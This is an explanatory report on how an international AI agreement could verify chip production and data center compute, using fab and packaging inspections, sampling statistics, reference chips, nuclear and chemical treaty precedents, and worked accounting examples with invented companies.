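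TSMC would also worry about its other customers, since a full wafer log would reveal competing companies' production plans. Inspectors don't need most of that log. Scher and colleagues note that phone chips may be made with the same processes as AI chips but are easy to tell apart from them. A plant could therefore give inspectors detailed records for AI chips and, for the rest, only enough information to show that it had categorized every wafer correctly.

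Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking chips from these few suppliers would be technically sufficient to bring new production under control. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so their analysis doesn't show that the suppliers or their governments would agree to the tracking.

### Inspecting the plants

Inspectors would visit fabrication plants to check whether the production records were accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included production tracking, but only three included plant inspections.

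*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspections to establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. Inspectors could count the lithography machines and measure the floor area to estimate the most the plant could produce. They could also take sample chips partway through production to check for any control mechanisms the agreement required. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that inspections also check that a plant stays below a production limit and makes only authorized designs.

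A capacity estimate would reveal little about one owner's chips. If a plant can start 20,000 wafers a month, for example, Alder's 1,200 wafers take up less than two days of its capacity. The plant could fit them in among phone chips without adding machines. Capacity checks are better suited to finding an entire undeclared production line.

To count one owner's chips, inspectors would have to watch production more closely. Baker lists several methods from nuclear arms control that a hypothetical agreement could use at advanced chip plants:

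- checking that the plant's layout matches its declared design;
- searching for undeclared chip-making machines;
- placing instruments on the production line;
- continuously monitoring what passes through the plant's exits.

Instruments on the production line could count wafers as they entered and left important steps. Inspectors could also check the photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each design. A plant needs a separate set for every chip model, so a set missing from the declaration would be a reason to ask what the plant was making.

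Exit monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which, according to Scher and colleagues, let inspectors monitor the exits of former missile plants for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much harder to monitor this way. The extra dies for Alder's 4,000 hidden chips would fit on about 68 wafers. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so one person could wheel them all out on a cart in three carriers. Inspectors would have to open or scan every carrier and match its contents to a batch record, and the plant would need to limit shipments to a few exits.

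Packaging plants are a better place to keep inspectors permanently. Every chip already goes through its final test there, and the test equipment records each result. Inspectors could watch the test, attach or record the chip's treaty number and seal the box for shipment. They would not need to see the processor's circuit design or learn the foundry's manufacturing methods.

Inspectors would still have to visit the foundry and memory plants to check the dies and memory stacks arriving at the packaging plant. Otherwise, a company could send some to an undeclared packaging line. Advanced packaging requires specialized machines, so inspectors should also track where they are sold and moved. The MIRI draft would already require approval for transfers of chip-making machines, and its annex could list packaging and test equipment by name.

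## Inspecting the data centers

Factory records show how many chips were shipped to a data center, but someone has to visit to check that they arrived and are still there. No country has yet inspected another's data centers under an AI agreement, so the visit described below combines published proposals with practice from nuclear, chemical and missile treaties. The example is the North site of Alder, an invented company that declared 133,100 chips there, with 131,600 installed and 1,500 kept as spares.

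### From the declaration to the rack count

Before the team travels, the treaty body turns Alder's declaration into a list with one line per chip, giving its model, number, hall, rack and slot. Alder also supplies floor plans. The IAEA checks the plans of nuclear plants on site, partly during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same at data centers, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster.

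The MIRI draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Twelve hours is long enough to empty several racks, so Alder should stop all movement of chips in and out of North as soon as it learns that inspectors have chosen the site. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar rule for missiles. The freeze should also cover Alder's South site and its depot, or trucks could bring chips from there to fill gaps at North. Cameras at the exits would show whether anyone broke the freeze before the team arrived. Baker and colleagues note that data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that reveal tampering.

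The team then counts racks. If North uses racks like Google's, with 64 chips on 16 boards, it should have 2,056 full racks and one with only four boards. Inspectors walk every row, compare it with the plan and look into the rooms marked as storage or offices. They would notice a missing or extra row without opening any equipment. But an empty rack can look much like a full one from the aisle, so they also have to check individual chips.

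### Drawing the random sample

Checking every chip would take months and disrupt the site, so inspectors check a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A record is false if, for example, the chip is missing or is a different model. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

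| Share of false records | False records at North | Checks needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 6,655 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,331 | 299 |
| 0.5% | about 666 | 598 |
| 0.1% | about 133 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of false records hardly depends on the size of the fleet, provided that the sample is a small part of it. The same 299 checks would be enough for 2 million chips. But 1% of 2 million is 20,000 chips, which is enough for a large cluster. If the parties want to detect a fixed number of false records, such as 1,000, inspectors need about 400 checks at North and about 6,000 in the larger fleet.

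A clean sample doesn't prove that every record is true. If 0.1% of the records were false, 299 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding one.

Inspectors also need to spread the sample across the site. If Alder had concentrated its false records in 1% of the racks, opening five racks and checking all 320 chips inside would be quicker, but the chance of opening one of the racks with false records would be only about 5%. Choosing 299 chips individually keeps that chance at 95%, but requires opening nearly 299 racks. If each check took ten minutes, five teams would need about ten hours for 299 chips and 100 hours for 2,995.

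Neither side should be able to steer the selection. After the freeze begins, the inspectors and Alder could each choose a secret number and exchange hashes of them, so that neither could change its number later. They would then reveal the numbers, combine them and use the result to seed a program that picks lines from the list.

These calculations cover only the chips that Alder listed at North. Inspectors could find unlisted chips in the halls by drawing a second sample from rack positions on the floor plan, but neither sample can reveal chips in another building.

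### Reading the identifier

For each selected chip, an Alder technician slides out the board and an inspector checks the chip's number against the list. In a liquid-cooled server, a metal plate usually covers the chip, and removing the plate could cause damage. So inspectors would probably read a label on the board, retrieve the chip's number electronically, and remove the plate from only a few chips.

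The calculation above holds only if checking a false record always exposes it. If forged labels fooled inspectors half the time, they would need 598 checks instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a false record when 1% of records are false. If forged labels always fooled them, checking more records wouldn't help.

Electronic checks are more trustworthy for merchant chips than for chips a developer designs itself. An inspector can buy an Nvidia GPU, study it and bring Nvidia's diagnostic software to a data center run by another company. Alder designed its own chip, so it also wrote the diagnostic software and the firmware, the built-in code that controls the chip. It could program both to report the declared number and model, regardless of what was actually installed.

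START I dealt with a similar dependence on the inspected side. According to Scher and colleagues, each country shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during flight tests, and had to supply any playback equipment and format information needed to interpret the data. Alder could likewise document its chip's low-level commands so that inspectors could write their own program to read the chip. The chip's responses would still come from Alder's firmware, so inspectors would also need physical evidence.

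### Checking the type of an in-house chip

The chips' declared speed is harder to verify than their number. Baker and colleagues point out that research on hardware security often assumes that the designer can be trusted but the manufacturer can't. But an owner that designs its own chips has a reason to understate their speed if an agreement limits total computing power. Alder's 244,200 chips, each 1.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, equal 366,300 H100e. By declaring a speed of 1.2 instead, Alder could hide about 73,000 H100e without moving any chips.

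One remedy is to keep reference chips. Inspectors would take finished chips at random from the packaging plant. They must choose the chips themselves, because Alder could otherwise supply slower ones. They would store some at each data center in a box sealed by both sides. During a visit, they could compare the size, markings, X-ray image and memory of a sampled chip with those of a reference chip. Inspectors might also get a TPU from an outside buyer such as Anthropic, but an independent sample of Amazon's Trainium would be harder to find.

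A match shows that the chip on the floor is the same model as the reference, but not how fast that model is. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for an approximate answer. For a precise one, a laboratory could remove a chip's layers one by one and scan each with a microscope. From the scans it could count the circuits that multiply and add:

$$\text{peak speed} = 2 \times \text{multiply-add circuits} \times \text{clock speed}$$

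The 2 is there because each multiply-add counts as two operations. If Alder's chip ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second, it would need about 990,000 of these circuits to reach its true 8-bit speed, but only about 790,000 to reach the lower declared speed. Alder could also understate the clock speed, so inspectors would have to measure it separately, perhaps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

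The scan destroys the chip, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using many copies of the chip and stripping each one down to a different layer. This is expensive, but the treaty body would need to do it only once for each chip design. It would then use the reference chips to check that the data center's chips had the same design.

Inspectors could also run an agreed benchmark, such as a long series of matrix multiplications, with their own inputs and clock. The score would prove only that the chip can run at least that fast, because Alder's software could deliberately slow it. Benchmarks are therefore better for detecting fake or broken chips than for detecting understated performance.

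Power meters work without Alder's software. If each chip and its share of the server used 1.5 kilowatts, a full rack would draw 96 kilowatts. Nearly all of that becomes heat, so inspectors could check the meter against the flow and temperature of the cooling water. If the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, the rack would need about 2.3 liters a second. Inspectors would have reason to look inside a rack with much more power and cooling than its declared chips require.

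These measurements are too coarse to count the chips at a whole site. North's installed chips would use about 197 megawatts at full load, and a 5% error would equal the power used by almost 6,600 chips. Idle chips would use much less. Wasil and colleagues also warn that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reference chips | The installed chip is the declared model | Doesn't show the model's speed |
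| Destructive scan | The design's maximum speed, if inspectors also know the clock speed | Slow, costly and reveals the design |
| Agreed benchmark | The chip is at least this fast | The owner can slow the chip |
| Power and heat | Equipment is roughly consistent with the declaration | Too coarse for an exact count |

Of these methods, sealed reference chips backed by a scan give the strongest evidence, because neither depends on the owner's software. They also require the owner to reveal the most about its design. A neutral laboratory could do the scan and report only the calculated speed, but both sides would have to trust the laboratory with one of the owner's most valuable secrets.

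### Seals, tags and the report

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or cabinet. A tag identifies an item and should be hard to copy or move. Inspectors could seal Alder's 1,500 spares in a cage and check the seal at the next visit, since Alder doesn't need constant access to them.

Installed chips are harder to seal. If 4% of North's installed chips failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 14 a day. With a seal on each rack, they would have to break each seal for a repair after less than five months on average. Sealing each board would cause fewer interruptions but would take 32,900 seals. Scher and colleagues quote an undated figure of more than 23,000 IAEA seals at nuclear facilities worldwide, so one data center could need more seals than all those facilities combined. For working halls, it makes more sense to tag the boards, put cameras on the aisles and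 exits, and require a log entry for every replacement.

At the end of the visit, the team writes a report listing the rack count, the number of chips selected, the mismatches, any broken seals and anything it couldn't check. For example, the team might report that 296 of 299 chips matched, two had been replaced and the replacements properly logged, and one was missing. Alder can add an explanation, but it shouldn't be able to change the findings. The treaty body would decide separately whether the findings justified a challenge inspection.

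### Managed access

Inspectors counting chips could also see how racks, cables and cooling equipment are arranged, which can show how the owner builds large clusters. That knowledge may be as valuable as the chip design. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, inspection data could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work. An agreement therefore needs managed access, meaning limits on inspections that protect such secrets but still let inspectors verify what they came to verify.

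The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting confidential information during inspections. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all.

At North, Alder could cover the cables and all the boards that inspectors hadn't selected. A technician would handle the equipment, and photographs would stay at the site in a safe sealed by both sides. The public report would give only totals. But the covers could hide undeclared chips. If Alder covered 20 rooms and hid an undeclared cluster in one of them, inspectors who could open five would have only a one in four chance of finding it. Alder should therefore cover individual pieces of equipment where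 possible, not whole rooms.

The War on the Rocks essay argues for a stricter standard called filterability. The inspection method should separate evidence of compliance from other information, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A serial number check comes close to this standard because its result can be a simple match or mismatch. But frequent checks could reveal how often chips fail, and a government could later analyze stored records with better AI. According to the essay, it is still conjecture whether any system could meet the standard against a determined state.

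Military sites are the hardest to inspect. The MIRI draft would let them use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. This might make an agreement possible, but it would also give the owner an obvious place to hide chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would be easier for new data centers than for existing ones.

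Governments have failed to agree on access before. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspections. The War on the Rocks essay treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Negotiators can use the sampling arithmetic to work out what 299 checks would detect, but they would still have to decide whether to accept a 5% chance of missing a violation.

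### How earlier inspections worked

Under nuclear safeguards, IAEA inspectors leave equipment in place between visits, including cameras and seals that let them keep relying on what they learned on the last visit. Scher and colleagues cite more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, but do not date these figures. This system took time to build, and the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

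Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023. The convention's inspectors still visit commercial chemical plants, a useful precedent for visiting private data centers.

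New START relied on fewer inspections of much larger objects. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and together they completed 328.

The visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Russia formally closed its sites to inspection in August 2022, complaining that flight bans, visa problems and payment difficulties kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia halted the treaty's data exchanges in 2023 and that New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no inspection system to replace it.

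Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not holding talks (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They would still need to negotiate an inspection agreement before inspectors could return.

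Much of this practice would work for chips: detailed declarations, unique identifiers, movement freezes, cameras, managed access and supervised destruction. An AI agreement should also guarantee visas, flights and payments, so that a dispute over travel can't end inspections. But 18 visits a year would be far too few without other monitoring, because chips are much easier to replace between visits than missile silos. A technician can swap a board of chips in minutes. The MIRI draft therefore calls for continuous verification at declared data centers, with inspectors and cameras among the possible methods. Large sites would probably need resident inspectors, who could draw small samples often and without warning.

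### Letting chips report their own location

Chips could also report where they are. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each chip uses its secret key to sign replies to servers around the world. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the reply time *t* sets a maximum distance:

$$d_{\max} = 200\ \text{km/ms} \times \frac{t}{2}$$

A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometers from the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. The treaty body could check every chip this way each day without sending anyone into the building. It would learn only each chip's general location, which protects the owner's secrets, but it couldn't tell whether a chip was in a declared data center or in a warehouse across the road.

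The main danger is that someone copies a chip's key, because a computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place while the chip was hundreds of kilometers away. Some existing chips, including the H100, have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the keys are protected. They estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years.

The operator of a merchant chip would have to extract the key from hardware that another company designed to protect it. The designer of an in-house chip might avoid this by keeping a copy when it created the key, building in a hidden way to read it, or approving new firmware that signed false replies. Inspectors could supervise the creation of keys and cancel stolen ones, but they would still have to check the design for hidden circuits.

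A separate security processor could reduce this dependence on the owner. Scher and Thiergart describe one that both sides trust, enclosed with the AI chip in a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that developing the processor would take one to two years, and mass-producing and installing it another year. It could be added to existing chips, but inspectors would have to find each chip, supervise the installation, and return to check the cases.

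## Judging whether a gap in the count is a violation

When company accounts, factory records and inspections give different numbers of chips, the cause could be a late delivery or a hidden cluster. The treaty body therefore has to decide in advance how large a gap it must be able to detect, how quickly, and how it will respond.

### Missing material in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with what is physically there. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the difference material unaccounted for (MUF):

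$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{increases} - \text{decreases}) - \text{closing stock found}$$

If a nuclear plant handles countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem. If it handles powders or liquids, a nonzero MUF is normal, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

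Nuclear inspectors use the significant quantity and the detection time to help judge a gap. The significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines the detection time as the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, because a state might need only one to three weeks to turn plutonium compounds into weapon parts. It is a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

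The third number is the chance that the judgment is right. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA's advisory group recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases.

Large plants can't meet that standard by measurement alone. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a calculation for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, inspectors could reliably detect plutonium losses only of 246 kilograms or more, which is over 30 significant quantities.

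Gaps can also take years to explain. By 1994, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its equipment and measure the residue inside, but the operator agreed only after an advocacy group made the gap public. The work cost $100 million and took two more years. In 2005, accountants at Britain's Thorp plant noticed a discrepancy caused by a leak, not theft. The leak contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium and had been growing for eight months.

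### A goal quantity for chips

The equivalent of the significant quantity for chips is a goal quantity, the smallest amount of missing compute that the verification system should reliably detect. One way to set it is to start from a training run that the parties would not want anyone to carry out in secret. The number of operations in a run is:

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the peak speed of each, *u* is the share of that speed reached in practice and *t* is the time in seconds. For 100,000 H100e running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

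$$C = 10^5 \times 0.99\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{26}$$

That is about eight times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and about 60% of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger, but a secret run of this size would still seriously violate most proposed limits.

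A goal quantity of 100,000 H100e is also small compared with the largest fleets. It is about 2% of the 5 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Google held at the end of 2025, though the comparison is approximate because Epoch's estimate uses 8-bit speeds. Diversion on this scale is realistic. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls, although an A100 has only about a third of an H100's 16-bit speed.

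The figure depends heavily on what an agreement prohibits. The run above uses 9 million chip-days, so 50,000 H100e could complete it in 180 days. The MIRI draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 10²⁴ operations, which about 325 H100e could reach in 90 days. Inspectors could not find so few chips by comparing fleet totals, so they would have to track chips individually.

A goal quantity for chips is also more arbitrary than one for plutonium, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, whereas nothing in particular happens at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium is disputed, since some outside estimates of the amount needed are much lower. Better algorithms also change how much capability a given amount of compute can produce, a point made in the War on the Rocks essay. The parties should therefore review the goal quantity regularly and expect to lower it.

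The detection time should be shorter than the run, which here means less than 90 days. If owners balanced their accounts only once a quarter, chips that disappeared on the first day could be used to finish the run before the treaty body received the figures. Setting up a hidden cluster would take time, but the treaty body shouldn't count on that delay.

### How accurate the count must be

Suppose an owner has 2 million chips, each equal to one H100. The treaty body compares the declared total with an independent count from production records. The standard error, σ, is the typical size of the error in that comparison. If the errors follow a bell curve, 5% of honest owners will appear to have a gap larger than 1.645σ, so the treaty body sets its alarm there to get a false-alarm rate of 5%. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, a real gap must be another 1.645σ larger:

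$$G = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma = \frac{100{,}000}{3.29} \approx 30{,}000$$

This is 1.5% of the fleet. The table shows how quickly detection gets worse as the error grows.

| Standard error | Share of fleet | Alarm level | Chance of detecting 100,000 missing chips | Smallest gap detected 95% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | 1.5% | 50,000 | 95% | 100,000 |
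| 60,000 | 3% | 99,000 | 51% | 197,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 165,000 | 26% | 329,000 |
| 220,000 | 11% | 362,000 | 12% | 724,000 |

The estimate in the last row is about as good as open sources can provide. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. If it is a 90% interval, like those Epoch AI reports for AI developers' compute, the standard error is about 425,000 H100e, or 11% of the central estimate. The smallest reliably detectable gap in Google's declaration would then be 1.4 million H100e, or 14 goal quantities. Some estimates from open sources are worse, such as the early overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 fleet.

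The treaty body can still use open sources to decide when to question an owner. If satellite images showed a large new data center and the owner declared no new chips, the treaty body should ask why. Harack and colleagues also expect methods that need no cooperation to reveal the broad shape of another state's computing infrastructure. But to find 100,000 missing chips in a fleet of 2 million, the treaty body needs confidential records from suppliers and the owner.

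Some supplier records, such as wafer counts, are also too imprecise. Wafer counts would overstate the fleet by about 4% if the yield were 72% instead of an assumed 75%, so the treaty body should use the packaging plant's count of finished chips. Requiring an overall error of 1.5% would not be unusual by nuclear standards, since the IAEA expects errors of about 0.2% at enrichment plants and 1% at plants that separate plutonium.

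The demand becomes harder to meet as fleets grow. For 5 million chips, the standard error would have to be 0.6%. Slow diversion is also hard to detect, because an owner who removed 25,000 chips each quarter would usually stay below the alarm level of 50,000. The treaty body could add up the gaps from four quarters, but if the quarterly errors were independent, the standard error would double and the chance of detecting the missing 100,000 chips would fall to about 50%.

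Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because inspectors can count them. The IAEA applies these statistical tests only to plants that handle loose material. For individual items, it expects the records to match the count exactly. Once the packaging plants and the owner have filed complete lists of serial numbers, a computer can compare the lists and identify missing chips. The statistics remain useful for older chips without reliable records and for checking that the lists are complete.

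### A worked reconciliation

Birch, another invented company, declares 2 million chips of its own design at the end of December. Each chip equals one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.2 in 8-bit. But Birch's asset register lists 1,905,000 chips, its suppliers' records imply 2,230,000 after subtracting the sales Birch has reported, and inspectors counting racks find 1,880,000 installed.

The table adjusts each figure to measure the same thing as the declaration, which is the number of chips in Birch's possession not yet certified as destroyed.

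| Line | Accounts | Production | Inspection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Figure first reported | 1,905,000 | 2,230,000 | 1,880,000 |
| Received but not yet invoiced | +40,000 | | |
| Shipped in December, received in January | | −45,000 | |
| Awaiting installation | | | +65,000 |
| Spares | +35,000 | | +35,000 |
| Failed, still in storage | +20,000 | | +20,000 |
| Certified destroyed | | −30,000 | |
| Unit conversion | | −35,000 | |
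| **Adjusted figure** | **2,000,000** | **2,120,000** | **2,000,000** |
| **Difference from declaration** | **0** | **+120,000** | **0** |

The unit conversion corrects a reporting mistake. One supplier delivered 175,000 chips but reported them as 210,000 H100e, a figure based on their 8-bit speed. The treaty body had added the 210,000 to the other suppliers' figures as if it were a number of chips.

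Delays in recording deliveries can be just as misleading in a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If Birch's fleet grew at that rate, a four-week delay would create a gap of about 160,000 chips, which is more than the goal quantity.

Birch should have to prove every adjustment. The chips it received in January should match the plant's December shipping records, and it should have certificates for the destroyed chips. Otherwise Birch could close the 120,000-chip gap by reporting that many more chips as scrap. The IAEA's glossary calls unverified entries that an operator could use in this way "MUF tuners".

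The accounts and the inspection both agree with Birch's declaration, but that is weak evidence in its favor, because they would also have agreed with Alder's declaration despite its 4,000 hidden chips. The production figure matters more. With a standard error of 30,000, random error would produce a gap of 120,000 or more in only about one case in 32,000. That calculation doesn't allow for simple mistakes, such as entering the same batch twice, so the gap justifies an investigation but doesn't yet show a violation.

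### From a discrepancy to a finding

The IAEA treats an inconsistency in the records as a discrepancy, and a significant difference in a plant's material balance as a possible anomaly. If the state's explanations and routine inspections are not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspectors don't visit. An AI agreement could follow a similar sequence, with deadlines short enough that a training run could be stopped before it finishes.

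The treaty body first sends Birch the serial numbers that appear in the plant's records but not in Birch's account, and gives it a week to explain them. Suppose Birch says that the plant tested 25,000 chips twice and recorded them both times, and that Birch sold another 70,000 to a cloud company but forgot to report the sale. The plant's test results confirm the duplicates, but the buyer's account lists only 30,000 of the 70,000 chips. That leaves 65,000 without an adequate explanation.

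Over the next two weeks, inspectors visit the buyer, check larger samples at Birch's depots and look for chips with altered numbers. They find 5,000 of the missing chips in the buyer's warehouse, so 60,000 are still missing.

Delivery records then show that several trucks went to a building that Birch never declared. The treaty body requests a challenge inspection of the building under managed access. If Birch or its government refuses, the treaty body should record the refusal as evidence, though not as proof. The IAEA lists denial of access as an example of a possible anomaly.

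Two weeks later, the treaty body issues a finding. It should state how many chips are still missing, what inspectors checked and which explanations they rejected. "Unresolved" should be a possible result, because a fire or a theft could leave Birch unable to account for chips it never hid.

Birch still has to account for the remaining 60,000 chips, even though they are fewer than the goal quantity. The goal quantity is the amount the system can reliably detect, not an allowance. The 60,000 chips could complete the same 3 × 10²⁶-operation run in about 150 days.

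The whole process takes 35 days. If owners balanced their accounts every month and filed them within 10 days, the longest delay between a chip's disappearance and a finding would be about 75 days. With quarterly accounts, it would be about 135 days, long enough for a 90-day run to finish. The IAEA's normal schedule would be too slow because states have up to 30 days to report an inventory and the agency usually takes up to 60 days to report the results of an inspection.

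### Who decides, and the cost of being wrong

At the IAEA, inspectors report the facts, but a Board of Governors made up of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency requested a special inspection of two sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, but it could not force the country to open the sites.

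Under an agreement between the United States and China, a council of two also could not reach a finding against either member without its consent. The War on the Rocks essay proposes that a jointly run technical secretariat compare the records and request managed access, and that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. The secretariat should be able to issue its factual report without a vote. Each government could then decide whether to suspend its own obligations.

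The accused party also shouldn't be able to block a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments find it hard to accuse each other openly. An AI agreement would do better to have the secretariat start the process automatically when a gap passes the alarm level.

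A single alarm would usually be false. Suppose one balance in 100 conceals a diversion, and the test detects 95% of diversions with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 balances, the test would produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of alarms would be correct. If a second, fully independent test with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance of a diversion would rise to 78%. In practice, the two tests might share some errors, which would make the second alarm weaker evidence.

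A false accusation could expose an honest company's secrets and give its government a reason to leave the agreement. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore them or switch off the equipment. Missing a real violation could let one side train a powerful model in secret while the other kept to the limits. Lyman argues that after the September 11 attacks, nuclear safeguards should accept more false alarms to improve the chance of detection.

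For chips, the acceptable false-alarm rate can differ at each step. A letter asking for an explanation is a small burden, so a 5% rate is reasonable there. With ten owners filing monthly accounts, that rate would produce about six unnecessary letters a year. A challenge inspection or a finding of violation should require much stronger evidence, preferably a list of missing serial numbers and a second, independent source. If the parties wanted a 1% false-alarm rate from the start, they could keep the same 95% chance of detection by reducing the standard error from about 30,000 chips to 25,000.

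## Looking for chips and sites that were never declared

The treaty body noticed that Birch's chips were missing only because packaging plants had recorded them. So it also has to search for chips and buildings that aren't in any of its records.

A search for undeclared chips and sites can't give the same assurance as a check of declared stock, because inspectors can sample from a list at a declared site but have no list of undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was regularly visiting its declared facilities.

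A search that finds nothing makes a hidden site less likely but can't rule it out. If *h* is the chance that a site exists and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then the chance that it exists after an empty search is:

$$h' = \frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}$$

If *h* is 10% and *d* is 80%, an empty search lowers the chance to about 2%. If *d* is only 25%, the chance is still almost 8%.

An owner that designs and operates its own chips is harder to catch because fewer outsiders are in a position to expose it. Nvidia sometimes checks on the companies that buy its chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled into China, describes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody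 has proved where the other 50,000 went, which together have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. The gap came to light because the seller and the operator were separate companies.

Google would still need Broadcom to keep quiet to hide a batch of TPUs. A group that designs its own chips and has them made in its own country might need only a foundry, a memory maker and a packaging plant to keep quiet, all under the same government. Suppose each outside company that knows about a secret shipment has an independent 20% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it is then 74% with six such companies and 36% with two.

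### How much power a hidden cluster needs

Large-scale AI development is detectable because it needs large physical sites, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). The size of those sites depends mostly on electricity.

Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had about 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the servers and network, without the cooling. That works out at 864 H100e per megawatt, so a cluster equal to the goal quantity of 100,000 H100e would need:

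$$\frac{100{,}000}{864} \approx 116 \text{ megawatts of IT power}$$

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, according to Epoch AI, which brings the whole facility to 139–174 megawatts.

Less efficient chips need more power for the same computing capacity. The table applies the same calculation to other sites, using estimates from Epoch AI's directory, including its entries *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*. The H100 row uses 1,472 watts of IT power per chip, which Epoch AI derived from disclosures by the cloud company CoreWeave.

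| Hardware | H100e per megawatt | IT power for 100,000 H100e (MW) | Whole facility (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2, mainly newer Nvidia chips | 1,175 | 85 | 102–128 |
| Stargate Abilene, March 2026 | 864 | 116 | 139–174 |
| Google Omaha, four models of TPU | 840 | 119 | 143–179 |
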